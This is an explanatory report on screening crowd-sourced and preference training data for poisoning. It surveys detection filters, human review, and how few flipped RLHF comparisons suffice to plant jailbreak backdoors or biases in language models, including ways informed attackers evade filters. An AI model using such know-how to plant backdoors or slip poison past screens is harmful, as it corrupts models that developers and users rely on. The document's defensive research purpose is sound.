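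An encoder pretrained on other data avoids the need to train on the suspect data before screening it, but it may separate the poison less well. A model trained on the poison may represent triggered samples differently because it has learned what the trigger predicts. The pretrained encoder has not learned this, so if the trigger is one misspelled word, it may represent a review almost the same way with or without that word. Pretrained encoders are therefore likely to work better on poison with unusual content than on ordinary text with a small trigger.

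In tests, spectral scores were unreliable even when computed with a model trained on the suspect data. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Sift*, used the scores to select the least suspicious images from a class that an attacker had targeted. When the attacker had given images false labels, 82.7% of the selected images were clean, compared with 83.3% for a random selection. The scores did worse than chance against two of the four attacks tested. An attacker can also design poison whose representations resemble those of clean data, and Gao's team cite one such attack that evaded activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE.

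### Watching how a model learns each sample

Gao's team built their own filter, Telltale, for companies that gather data from a crowd and sell it to several developers. Such a company wants to clean the data once, before any customer trains on it. Telltale needs no trusted reference set, but the company has to train a trial model on the suspect data. The filter then examines how each sample's loss changes over time:

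1. Train the model for many epochs, or passes through the data, and record every sample's loss in each one.
2. Discard the record from before the model's validation loss levelled off, because the differences are clearer afterwards.
3. Compress the rest of the record with a small neural network, which removes some of the noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a sequence by how quickly and how strongly it fluctuates.
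5. Group samples with similar results and remove those that fall outside the main group.

Without the Fourier transform, recall fell to 83% and the false-positive rate rose to 40%. The grouping method also matters. A method that always forms two groups flagged about half of the samples in a clean dataset, because it had to assign some of them to the second group.

The team compared Telltale with two earlier filters, CT and ASSET, which also train a model but need a trusted reference set. CT adds clean samples with random labels to the training data, so the model can't learn the ordinary task but still learns the backdoor. CT treats the samples whose labels the model still predicts as suspicious. ASSET trains a model to have low loss on trusted data and high loss on the whole suspect set, so that only poisoned samples end with a high loss. The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of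 small photographs in ten categories. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Test | Telltale | CT | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison with correct labels | 95.5%, 0.6% | 12.0%, 8.3% | 90.7%, 1.5% |
| Backdoor that works on only one class of image | 97.6%, 0.5% | 96.8%, 2.4% | 73.4%, 37.5% |
| Poison designed to resemble clean data | 95.3%, 2.0% | 93.5%, 4.9% | 65.3%, 24.6% |
| No poison | –, 1.2% | –, 6.6% | –, 37.0% |

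Telltale also detected 99.4% of the poisoned samples in a set of film reviews and 95.4% in a set of short questions, with false-positive rates below 0.4%. Its lowest recall was 94.65%, on recordings of spoken digits. That result and the 2.0% false-positive rate in the table are slightly worse than the limits given in the paper's abstract.

Because poison is rare, most of Telltale's flags can still be false alarms. The correctly labelled poison made up 25 of the 50,000 training images (0.05%). Telltale caught about 24 of them and wrongly flagged about 300 clean images, a precision of roughly 7%. The developer can easily spare 300 images, but should pool the flags by contributor before accusing anyone.

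For language models, the record may be too short. Telltale's main tests used 50 to 400 epochs of training, and its text models were small classifiers. Developers may fine-tune a language model for only a few epochs; *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* used three. A curator could train a small stand-in model for longer, but Gao's team didn't test whether this would expose poison in written answers.

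### Searching for more of what the collector has already found

A collector who has caught one malicious contributor has some known bad examples. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, use such examples to find others. Like UTrace, which traces a finished model's errors, their method compares gradients. It ranks each training sample by

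similarity = cos(gradient of the known bad examples, gradient of the sample)

The result is 1 if both push the model in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The collector removes the highest-ranked samples.

The known examples can also be harmful replies that a trained model has produced, but this works poorly when the replies are long, because most of the words are harmless and dilute the signal from the few that matter. Pan's team therefore found their examples in the training data. A safety classifier flagged fewer than 200 suspicious samples, and people checked them. A collector who finds examples this way doesn't have to wait for a finished model to produce harmful replies, and could in principle take the gradients from an existing model.

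For the main test, the team added 97 harmful exchanges from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' conversations, to about 41,700 acceptable chatbot exchanges. A second test added 65 harmful exchanges from XSTest-Response. The team compared their method with three moderation classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise harmful text. Each filter removed 100 samples.

| Filter | ToxicChat recall | ToxicChat precision | XSTest recall | XSTest precision |
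|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data attribution with Llama 3 8B | 53% | 51% | 86% | 57% |
| Wildguard | 47% | 46% | 89% | 59% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 33% | 86% | 57% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 17% | 16% | 29% | 19% |

Attribution wrongly removed only about 50 clean samples, or 0.1% of the total. But it beat Wildguard by just five samples on ToxicChat and lost by two on XSTest, even though it used examples that people had checked.

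The team then retrained Llama 3 on the filtered data. Of 30 harmful prompts from ToxicChat, the model complied with 26, compared with 28 before filtering and 20 for a model trained without the harmful exchanges. Filtering helped much more on 20 prompts from XSTest, where the number it complied with fell from ten to one. The tests are small, but they suggest that catching half of the harmful samples may achieve little.

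Attribution is more flexible than a moderation classifier because the known examples define what it looks for. In another test, Pan's team added 150 gender-biased examples, which moderation classifiers aren't designed to catch, to 10,000 short biographies. The 100 samples removed included 41% or 45% of the biased ones, depending on the model. However, the method can't search for a kind of poison the collector has never seen. The team also warn that attackers may be able to manipulate the similarity scores to hide their samples.

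### Looking for agreement between several rankings

Poisoned samples are useful to an attacker only if they influence the model, and a small number can do this only if they push it in the same direction. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reason that this shared influence should leave a repeated pattern in the data. Their filter looks for such patterns in pictures paired with captions or other text. It uses CLIP, a pretrained model that gives related pictures and texts similar representations, so it doesn't train anything on the suspect data.

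TraceGuard measures six features of each picture-text pair. Two show whether pairs with similar pictures also have similar texts, and whether pairs with similar texts also have similar pictures. Two others measure mismatches between a pair's neighbours by picture and its neighbours by text. The fifth is how often the pair's most common phrase occurs in the whole dataset. The sixth is how much better the text would fit its neighbours if one phrase were removed.

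A single odd feature often has an innocent explanation, so the filter looks for agreement:

1. Combine the six features into five rankings, from most to least suspicious.
2. Count how many of the rankings place each pair in their top 10%.
3. Choose the ranking that agrees best with the others, and decide how much of its top end to treat as suspicious.
4. Look for an uncommon phrase that many of the suspicious pairs share. If there is one, replace the suspicious set with every pair that contains it, provided the new set stands out more clearly.
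5. If no phrase connects them, look for a sharp drop in the underlying feature values and cut there instead.

For step 3, the filter tries several fractions, p, and picks the one with the highest value of

p × (contrast − 2)

The contrast is the average count from step 2 among the selected pairs, minus the average among the rest. If the contrast is 4.0 for the top 5%, 3.5 for the top 10% and 2.1 for the top 20%, the values are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.02, so the filter selects the top 10%. The collector doesn't need to know how much poison there is.

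Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The older filter with the highest average recall removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on a model trained on the filtered data.

High recall didn't always stop the attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. A separate check confirmed that the missed poison was responsible, because the attack succeeded 79% of the time when the researchers removed only the detected poison and 1.6% when they removed all of it. A collector who needs to leave very few poisoned samples in the data therefore can't rely on high average recall.

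Li's team also report several conditions under which the filter fails:

- **Little poison.** When the team varied the amount of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed it at all four levels tested below 5%. Malicious contributors to a large project would probably supply much less than 5%.
- **No poison.** The filter removed 5–10% of clean datasets from a single source and 20% of a clean dataset from mixed sources. If no fraction stands out in step 3, it falls back on the smallest one, so it has no way of concluding that the data is clean.
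- **An informed attacker.** Someone who knew the method could vary the wording of the planted text. Against one attack, this cut recall to 13%. Against another, changing both pictures and text cut recall to 1%, but it also made the attack itself much weaker.

In the last case, hiding the repeated pattern eliminated most of the attack's effect, which partly supports the idea behind TraceGuard. But the first attack shows that hiding the pattern doesn't always weaken an attack. The team also warns against treating a removal as proof that a contributor meant harm.

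Most published tests are also easier than real screening. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* that researchers usually test a defence against one attack at a time, although several people may poison the same large dataset. Alex's team planted several backdoors in one model without greatly reducing its ordinary accuracy. TraceGuard recovered only part of the poison when the data contained more than one attack.

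### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can read a sample and decide whether it belongs in the training data. This method needs no training on the suspect data and works on written answers, so it seems well suited to demonstrations and chatbot conversations. The results depend heavily on whether the model is told what to look for.

Draganov's team tested a judge on several known kinds of poison. In the basic version, the judge first read 1,000 samples to identify suspicious themes, then removed every sample that matched them. It removed all the samples that contained a conspicuous trigger word and 6.0% of the other samples in that dataset, though the researchers consider these harmful even without the trigger. On a clean dataset, it removed 7.8% of the samples.

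A judge with a full description of the attack did better, catching every example in a dataset designed to give a model a harmful persona and wrongly removing only 0.07% of the rest. Collectors seldom have such a description before training, although an earlier incident may provide one.

The mathematics test in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* was closer to a real crowd-sourced project, with 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean examples. It covered ten set-ups. Nine used one of three programs for finding unusual text, applied to the instructions, the responses or both together. In the tenth, a language model judged whether each example suited the task, answered the question, was safe and respected privacy.

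Five of the ten set-ups found no poison. The best, which examined only the responses, had a recall of 39% and a precision of 37%. Another had a recall of 40% but a precision of only 2%, and the researchers had first removed duplicate texts, apparently leaving only about five distinct poisoned instructions to find.

The quality judge had a recall of 4.1% and a precision of 1.7%. It must have flagged about 235 examples to catch four poisoned ones, and picking 235 at random would have caught about as many. The poisoned examples were well written, relevant and harmless to read, so their quality gave no grounds for rejecting them.

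These results are poor even though the researchers made the task easier by setting the three anomaly programs to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison. A real collector would have to guess that figure. The test covered one dataset and one type of attack, so other poison might be easier to find, but it shows that a clean result from these filters is weak evidence that crowd-sourced data is safe.

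Better instructions don't fully solve the problem. Draganov and colleagues found that some harmful training data passes filters even when the people running the filters know exactly how the attack works. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### What human reviewers catch

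Developers often treat human review as the final safeguard against bad data. Zeng's team tested this safeguard with 48 experts from three data-labelling companies. The team prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each set, using a different method for each set. Three different experts reviewed each set and decided whether each image was clean and matched its label.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poison that reviewers missed |
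|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8% |
| Image and label | 10 | 11% |
| Image only | 5 | More than 86% |

Expert reviewers were good at spotting false labels, such as "frog" on a picture of a ship. They did little better than chance when the label was correct and the attacker had made only small changes to the picture. Flagging 100 images at random would miss about 90% of the poisoned images. The reviewers also flagged 9% of the clean images, so nearly half of their flags were wrong even when the poisoned images had false labels.

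The experiment used very small pictures from a single dataset, and the team didn't test text. Readers may notice a strange phrase more easily than a faint change to a photograph. The same problem probably affects written answers, though, because a reviewer checking for correctness has no reason to reject a correct answer that contains a trigger.

### Why a small trusted reference set is hard to get

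Many filters, including CT and ASSET, need a trusted reference set, which can be as small as a hundred samples. Zeng's team found that some defences stop working if even a tiny part of this set is poisoned. One detector that relied on 100 trusted images caught 99.95% of the poison. When a single poisoned image got into the set, it caught 3%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Other defences tolerated slightly more poisoned images. A method for removing backdoors from a trained model failed when eight of its 1,000 trusted images were poisoned.

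A collector could have people check randomly chosen samples from the crowd's data. If 0.5% of the data is poisoned and reviewers make mistakes at the rates Zeng's team measured, the chance of getting a completely clean set is as follows.

| How the collector chooses the set | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| At random, without review | 61% | 0.7% |
| With review, if the poison has false labels | 94% | 55% |
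| With review, if the poison has correct labels | 62% | 0.9% |

Review helps a great deal against false labels but does little to catch poisoned samples whose labels are correct. The collector also can't tell whether a given set of samples is clean. Employees could write the reference samples for a filter, which is safer but slow and expensive. Their samples may differ from the crowd's in style and subject, which could lead the filter to mistake ordinary contributions for poison.

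Zeng's team developed Meta-Sift to extract a clean set from the suspect data automatically. It assumes that a model trained only on clean samples will do badly on poisoned ones, and that less than half of the data is poisoned. Ideally, the method would divide the data in two in every possible way, each time training a model on one part and measuring its loss on the other. The division with the highest loss should have the clean samples in the training part and the poisoned ones in the other.

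Trying every division is impossible, so the method approximates the search:

1. Train a model briefly on all the data.
2. Use a second, small network to give each sample a weight between 0 and 1, where a high weight means that the sample belongs in the training part.
3. Adjust the weights so that a model trained on the highly weighted samples does worse on the others.
4. Repeat the process from different random starting points and combine the weights.
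5. Take the samples with the highest combined weights from each class.

The collector needs only a small reference set, so the method can ignore every doubtful sample. Zeng's team tested it on four image classification datasets, where it selected poison-free sets under a wide range of attacks. Defences performed about as well with these sets as with known clean data, or better. The team did not test it on written answers, which may have no classes to balance. The method may also leave out honest samples that are unusual, because a model trained on typical data does badly on those too.

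## Telling sabotage from honest disagreement in preference data

Filters that look for unusual samples are especially risky with preference data, because an unusual answer may be an opinion. Two people who compare the same pair of chatbot replies can choose differently without either being careless. Removing everyone who often disagrees with the majority will therefore exclude honest people along with saboteurs.

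### How preferences train a model

The standard method uses contributors' comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every reply a score. The Bradley–Terry model, the formula Hosseini's team used but without the trust values, predicts people's choices from these scores. A reply that scores one point more than its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points more should win 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the contributors' choices. The language model then writes new replies, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

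A thumbs-up rates a single reply without comparing it to another. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained models on such votes with a method that makes liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely.

Many preference judgements have no correct answer. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Raters also contradict themselves, and one in that paper's data scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people judged pairs from a public Anthropic dataset and matched the existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gold questions can therefore cover only the clearest comparisons, and agreement scores count every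 minority opinion as an error.

### How little poisoned data has changed a model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that false preferences could corrupt a reward model more easily than the finished chatbot. They reversed 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, and added a trigger to them. When the trigger was present, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the less harmful reply fell from 75% to 44%. Its accuracy on clean pairs didn't change. To get the backdoor into the final model, they had to poison about 5% of the data.

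Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Best-of-Venom* that poisoned preference data needs no artificial trigger. They added pairs that favoured replies praising or criticising a named company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. In one case, they added 3,500 such pairs to a dataset of 349,000. The reward model then chose the planted kind of reply over the originally preferred one about 90% of the time, up from 65%. The planted replies closely resembled the originals, and the team considered them hard to detect.

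Hillel's team simulated an attacker with less control, who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. When 200 of 2,000 votes were malicious, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. It still mostly gave the true answer to open questions, and the false claim appeared in only 16% of those answers even when half of 10,000 votes were malicious. Insecure code was easier to plant, appearing in 60% of open answers with 200 malicious votes among 2,000. The attack's effects on answers about the animal were much weaker when the model was trained with DPO.

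Sanderson's team tested both main training methods. With DPO, reversing 2% of the preference pairs was enough to make a small model comply with harmful requests every time the trigger appeared. With a reward model and reinforcement learning, reversing 5% had little effect unless the team had also poisoned the written demonstrations used earlier in training. Poisoning only the demonstrations also had almost no effect. A developer who tested each dataset separately might therefore consider both safe and still train a model with a working backdoor.

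Other recent results are less alarming. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that poisoning 10% of the preference pairs had only a limited effect under DPO. The models seem to have learned to rank the poisoned reply above the alternative without often producing such replies.

Researchers also disagree about whether a larger dataset offers protection. In Hillel's multiple-choice tests, 100 malicious votes still produced a success rate of 73% among 10,000 ordinary ones, against a baseline of 34%. But Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a theoretical result that the number of added pairs an attacker needs grows in proportion to the dataset. Their own analysis of a simple model suggests how both could be true. An attacker who wants to reach a chosen goal exactly must reverse at least

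size of the clean data's pull ÷ (2 × β)

comparisons, where the pull is how strongly the clean data would move the model away from that goal, and β is a training setting. Clean comparisons on the attacked topic add to the pull, but unrelated ones may add almost nothing. More data would then protect widely discussed topics better than obscure ones. Neither team tested this explanation.

Which comparisons a saboteur reverses can matter more than how many. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) reversed 0.5% of about 102,000 comparisons, choosing those most relevant to safety. The smaller of their two reward models then scored 83.1 on a safety test, down from 92.3, while its score on ordinary chat barely changed. When they reversed ten times as many comparisons at random, the safety score was 92.8, but the chat score fell by about five points.

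### Two raters who both score 68%

Suppose a rater judges 100 comparisons, 30 of which are contested because honest people disagree about them. An honest rater with a minority view agrees with the majority on 95% of the 70 uncontested comparisons but only 5% of the contested ones. The rater's overall agreement rate is then 68% (66.5 + 1.5 out of 100).

A saboteur whose sincere answers would match the majority 95% of the time reverses 30% of all answers at random. The submitted answer matches if it was ordinary and left alone, or unusual and then reversed:

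0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 68%

No cutoff on this score can separate such saboteurs from such minority raters. If a project had 50 of the former and 500 of the latter and removed both groups, about 9% of the raters removed would be saboteurs.

The next table adds a second saboteur, who answers sincerely except on the contested topic and reverses every answer there.

| Average result | Honest minority rater | Saboteur who reverses at random | Saboteur who targets the contested topic |
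|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Disagreements on the 70 uncontested items | 3.5 | 22.4 | 3.5 |
| Disagreements on the 30 contested items | 28.5 | 9.6 | 28.5 |
| Same answer when an item is repeated | 90.5% | 56.5% | 90.5% |

Where a rater's disagreements fall can help distinguish a random saboteur from an honest minority rater. Flagging anyone with at least ten disagreements on uncontested items catches the saboteur more than 99.9% of the time and flags the honest minority rater about 0.25% of the time. However, the collector has to know which items are contested. If a tenth of raters share the minority view and five other people judge each item, there is a 59% chance that none of the five holds that view. More than half of the contested items could then look uncontested, and the honest minority rater would appear to have about 20 disagreements on uncontested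 items, twice the threshold. With only one rater per comparison, the collector can't do this check at all.

**Repeated items.** If each slip or reversal is independent, as in the table, an honest rater shown the same items twice gives the same answer on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, and the random saboteur on 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5%. A collector who repeats 20 items and flags anyone who changes at least six answers will catch about 93% of random saboteurs and wrongly flag about 1% of honest raters.

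Ghafouri's team recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per person, each separated from its first appearance by at least 20 other items. In their example, this adds about 5% to the project's cost. But honest raters may be less consistent than assumed in the table. In the two datasets the team examined, the same person's scores on similar prompts differed by at least 15 points out of 100 for 20% of prompt pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. If honest raters changed their answers on a quarter of repeated items, the same limit would flag 38% of those raters.

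An honest rater with a minority view can explain the standard behind an unusual choice, and a reviewer can check whether the rater applies it to their other choices. But a saboteur can easily invent plausible reasons. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) reports that human checkers judged over 97.6% of generated explanations for deliberately wrong labels relevant and plausible.

Honest people can defend choices they never made. Wu showed raters the reply they had rejected, described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. The raters missed 91% of 200 such swaps. Their explanations for the swapped choices were as long as those for their real choices and took about as much time to write. The quality of an explanation is therefore weak evidence of whether a rater is honest or a saboteur.

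None of these checks separates an honest rater with a minority view from a saboteur who targets the contested topic. Both disagree with the majority on the same items, are equally consistent when asked again, and can give similar reasons. If the two are equally likely to give any particular set of answers, no statistical test on those answers can tell them apart. Seven such saboteurs would supply about 200 false comparisons, nearly as many as Rando and Tramèr reversed, although the comparisons they reversed also contained a trigger.

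A saboteur would stand out on a topic nobody else disputed, but so would an honest person with a rare opinion. A group of Sybil accounts could also make a settled topic look contested. The collector therefore needs evidence from outside the answers, such as shared payment details or accounts opened around the same time. A sudden change in someone's answers is less conclusive. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a rater's state during the work may systematically distort preferences, which could make an honest person look like someone who sabotages only some of their answers.

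### Two studies of unreliable preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues tested what happens when a collector removes inconsistent raters. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For each person and theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

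The study split the raters at the median for consistency and simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt. A prompt counted as harmful if the majority rated it above the middle of the scale. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Its detailed results give 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the 18.6% combines the two counts, filtering out inconsistent raters changed fewer verdicts than that figure suggests.

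The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the less consistent ones raises the average harm rating as well as reducing noise. The team found no separate group of bad raters, and demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

This is good evidence that filtering can change a dataset's values, but weaker evidence that the removed ratings were bad. Two prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in seriousness, so a careful rater who scores a mild question about weapons at 20 and a request for bomb instructions at 95 may look inconsistent by this measure. The team also says nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

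In another experiment, Wu measured how many false labels a reward model can tolerate by training two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the Anthropic comparisons with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped at random. The average score gap between preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped.

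The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why. If 90% of people prefer one reply, the fitted score gap between the two replies is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.2. After 16.3% of labels are swapped at random, about 77% favour that reply, and the gap falls to 1.2. The model still ranks the same reply first, so its accuracy on that pair doesn't change. A smaller gap alone therefore does less damage than "half the signal" suggests.

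False labels did much more harm on close calls than on clear ones. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Honest people are also most likely to disagree on close calls, so a filter is most likely to remove honest opinions from the comparisons that most need protection.

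### Whether to filter firmly or keep dissent

Developers have reason to filter firmly because a small number of false preferences can change a model without lowering its ordinary accuracy, so the damage may go unnoticed until the model is in use. Filtering can also improve the data. Shi's team removed the 4% of comparisons that appeared to contribute least to safety, which raised the safety scores of their two reward models from 92.3 to 94.2 and from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 10% at random had little effect, so developers can probably lose some honest comparisons without much harm.

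The argument against filtering is that it determines whose values count. Losing 5% of the data at random changes little, but if that 5% comes from people who share an unusual view, the view disappears from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that whose judgements count as human values is a political question. Choosing a technical cutoff can settle that question without anyone noticing.

Supporters of filtering can reply that keeping every rating also favours some contributors, because it gives saboteurs the same say as honest raters and careless answers the same weight as considered ones. If a minority opinion matters, the collector can recruit more people who hold it and verify them independently, instead of trusting every account that expresses it.

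Strict filters may exclude honest dissenters while admitting saboteurs. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, notes that common filters select pairs for a clear preference, good text and variety, and that carefully made poison can meet all three criteria. An honest person with an unusual opinion may find it harder to pass. Shi's team also found that removing more than 4% brought no further gain in safety, which they attribute to the loss of rare but informative borderline cases. Fleisig and colleagues found a similar limit, about 2% to 4% of annotators, when removing spammers from subjective tasks.

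Disagreement with the majority is a poor reason to remove a rater from a contested topic. A collector can filter firmly on evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as linked accounts or random answers to repeated items. Ghafouri's team similarly recommend that collectors exclude or give less weight to answers that reflect no real preference and keep genuine differences of opinion. This would protect honest raters with minority views, but it would also let through a saboteur who targets one topic. For that case, the remaining option is to limit any one rater's influence.

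### Limiting any one rater's influence

If five people compare two replies and vote three to two, one changed vote can reverse the majority label. If the model is trained on the share of votes instead, the same change moves the target only from 60% to 40%, and the minority's answers stay in the data. With 50 raters, one vote would move the share by only two points, but most projects can't afford that many for every comparison.

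A cap on each account's share of a topic's comparisons works even when every comparison has only one rater. If a topic has 200 comparisons and no account may supply more than 2% of them, a saboteur needs eight accounts to submit 30 false ones. Like other caps, it helps only if accounts are hard to create.

A collector can also give less weight to raters whose votes seem uninformative. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tests this on data from Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. The method estimates how well each person's ratings track a note's quality after allowing for ideology. The researchers corrupted 1,000 of 172,780 active raters, making a third vote by ideology, a third vote at random, and a third always vote "helpful". A randomly chosen honest rater scored higher than a randomly chosen corrupted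 one 96% of the time. Corrupted raters scored 0.475 on average and honest raters about 1, so the method reduced the corrupted raters' influence but did not eliminate it.

The corrupted raters in that test acted independently, and colluding raters may be harder to discount. The test also counts voting by ideology as corruption, although a sincere partisan might vote the same way. Reducing a rater's weight does less harm than removing them, but it still requires judging whose ratings are informative.

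A different method limits the influence of each comparison without judging the rater. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) measure how much a reversed label could change training:

impact = β × distance between the two replies' representations

The distance is the same whichever reply the rater chose, so a saboteur can't change it by reversing the label. The hard version of the method removes the K pairs with the greatest impact, where K is the largest number of false labels the developer expects. The soft version keeps them at reduced weight. With the settings from the main tests, the highest-impact pair kept about 9% of its normal weight.

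The team reversed 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons and measured how far the trained model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker reversed the highest-impact pairs, the difference was 0.155 without a defence, 0.064 with the soft version of the defence and 0.018 with the hard version. Against an attack designed to reach a particular goal, the improvement over a simpler defence that keeps the model close to its starting point was only 5% to 9%.

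Attacks on real projects are likely to affect far less than 30% of the data. Yang and colleagues found that when the attack was small, discarding or discounting honest comparisons could do more harm than good. The guarantee also fails if the developer sets K too low, and the main tests used simple models, not full language models. The method is therefore better suited to a dataset that the developer already suspects is heavily poisoned than to routine use.

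Dividing the work or the data differently can limit a malicious contributor's influence without discarding anyone's opinions. In the Anthropic dataset, the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the replies. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving these jobs to different people, so that no one contributor controls both the prompt and the ranking. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their attack was less effective when the reward model and the language model were trained on separate data, because the same poisoned pairs no longer influenced both.

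## Acting on a flag and testing the detector

After a flag, the collector must decide what to do with the samples and what to do about the person who sent them. Closing the person's account should require more evidence than discarding the samples, because a large project can easily spare 100 samples, but a worker who loses an account may lose an income.

### The possible responses

| Response | Effect on the poison | Cost if the contributor is honest |
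|---|---|---|
| Remove the contributor and all their work | Removes everything from that account and stops more arriving | Lost income and lost data |
| Remove only the suspicious samples | Leaves whatever the sample filter missed | A few lost samples |
| Reduce the contributor's weight | Weakens the poison without eliminating it | Their answers count for less |
| Quarantine the data | Keeps the poison out while more evidence arrives | Delay |
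| Collect the same items again | Replaces suspect answers with other people's | The price of the new work |
| Send the case to a reviewer | Depends on what the reviewer can see | Delay and reviewers' time |

Reducing a contributor's weight works best on ratings, where the collector averages many people's answers. It is less dependable against backdoors. Souly's pretraining experiment showed that a backdoor's strength doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of poison, so halving the poison's weight might stop an attack or barely affect it.

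Collecting the data again works well for labels, because the items stay the same. In the earlier example of 10,000 contributors, 50 of them malicious, the detector flags about 247 people, who supplied 2.5% of the million samples. If those items are randomly assigned for relabeling to the contributors who passed the detector, they will add about six poisoned labels. Replacing written demonstrations costs more, since somebody has to write each one from scratch.

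### When the evidence justifies removal

Let p be the probability that a contributor is malicious, C_fp the cost of removing an honest one, and C_fn the cost of missing a malicious one. The average costs of the two choices are

removing: (1 − p) × C_fp

keeping: p × C_fn

Removal is cheaper when

p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general form of this rule. The rule can justify acting on the less likely possibility. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

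If missing a malicious contributor is 50 times as harmful as removing an honest one, a contributor should be removed once the probability that they are malicious exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. That threshold is equivalent to odds of 1 to 50. If 0.5% of contributors are malicious, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 199. The evidence must therefore be 199 ÷ 50, or about four, times as likely to come from a malicious contributor as from an honest one.

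A flag from the example's detector is much stronger than that. The detector flags 95% of malicious contributors and 2% of honest ones, so a flag is 47.5 times as likely for a malicious contributor and raises the probability that a contributor is malicious to 19%. Given how much worse a miss is than a wrongful removal in this example, the collector should remove the flagged data even though about four in five flagged contributors are honest. If a miss were only four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold for removal would be 20%, just above the probability after a flag.

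Both costs should be measured against the correct decision. Suppose replacing a contributor's work costs $100, and an undetected malicious contributor does $5,000 of damage. Catching that contributor would also have cost $100, so C_fn is $4,900. Elkan found costs measured from different baselines in a well-known set of loan data. Refusing a good customer had a cost of 1 and refusing a bad one had a cost of 0, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

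The probability also has to be right. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, notes that this threshold can be used directly only if the model is calibrated and the data is representative. In a calibrated detector, about 2% of the contributors with a score of 2% really are malicious. Many detectors learn from test data in which malicious contributors are far more common than in a real project, so the collector has to correct their scores:

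corrected odds = reported odds × (malicious ÷ honest in the project) ÷ (malicious ÷ honest in the training data)

If half of the contributors in the detector's training data were malicious, a reported probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. In a project where 0.5% of contributors are malicious, the corrected odds are 9 to 199, a probability of 4.3%. The 2% threshold for the corrected probability corresponds to a reported probability of about 80%. The correction assumes that malicious contributors behave the same way in the project as in the detector's training data, which would be false for a new kind of attack.

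Some methods also give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. Elkan notes this problem in naive Bayesian classifiers, which usually rank cases well but multiply pieces of evidence as if they were independent. The Dawid–Skene method multiplies evidence in the same way. A collector who uses such a method should choose the cutoff by testing it on known cases.

A fixed C_fn is also a simplification. Missing someone who submitted 1,000 samples is worse than missing someone who submitted ten. The damage also depends on how much other poison remains. If the model can tolerate 100 poisoned samples, missing one contributor who submitted 100 does no harm, but missing a second may be enough to create a backdoor.

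### What human review adds

Suppose reviewers examine everyone the detector flags. They correctly confirm 90% of the malicious contributors in that group as malicious, and wrongly confirm 5% of the honest ones. The collector removes only the contributors they confirm.

| Average result | Detector alone | Detector and reviewers |
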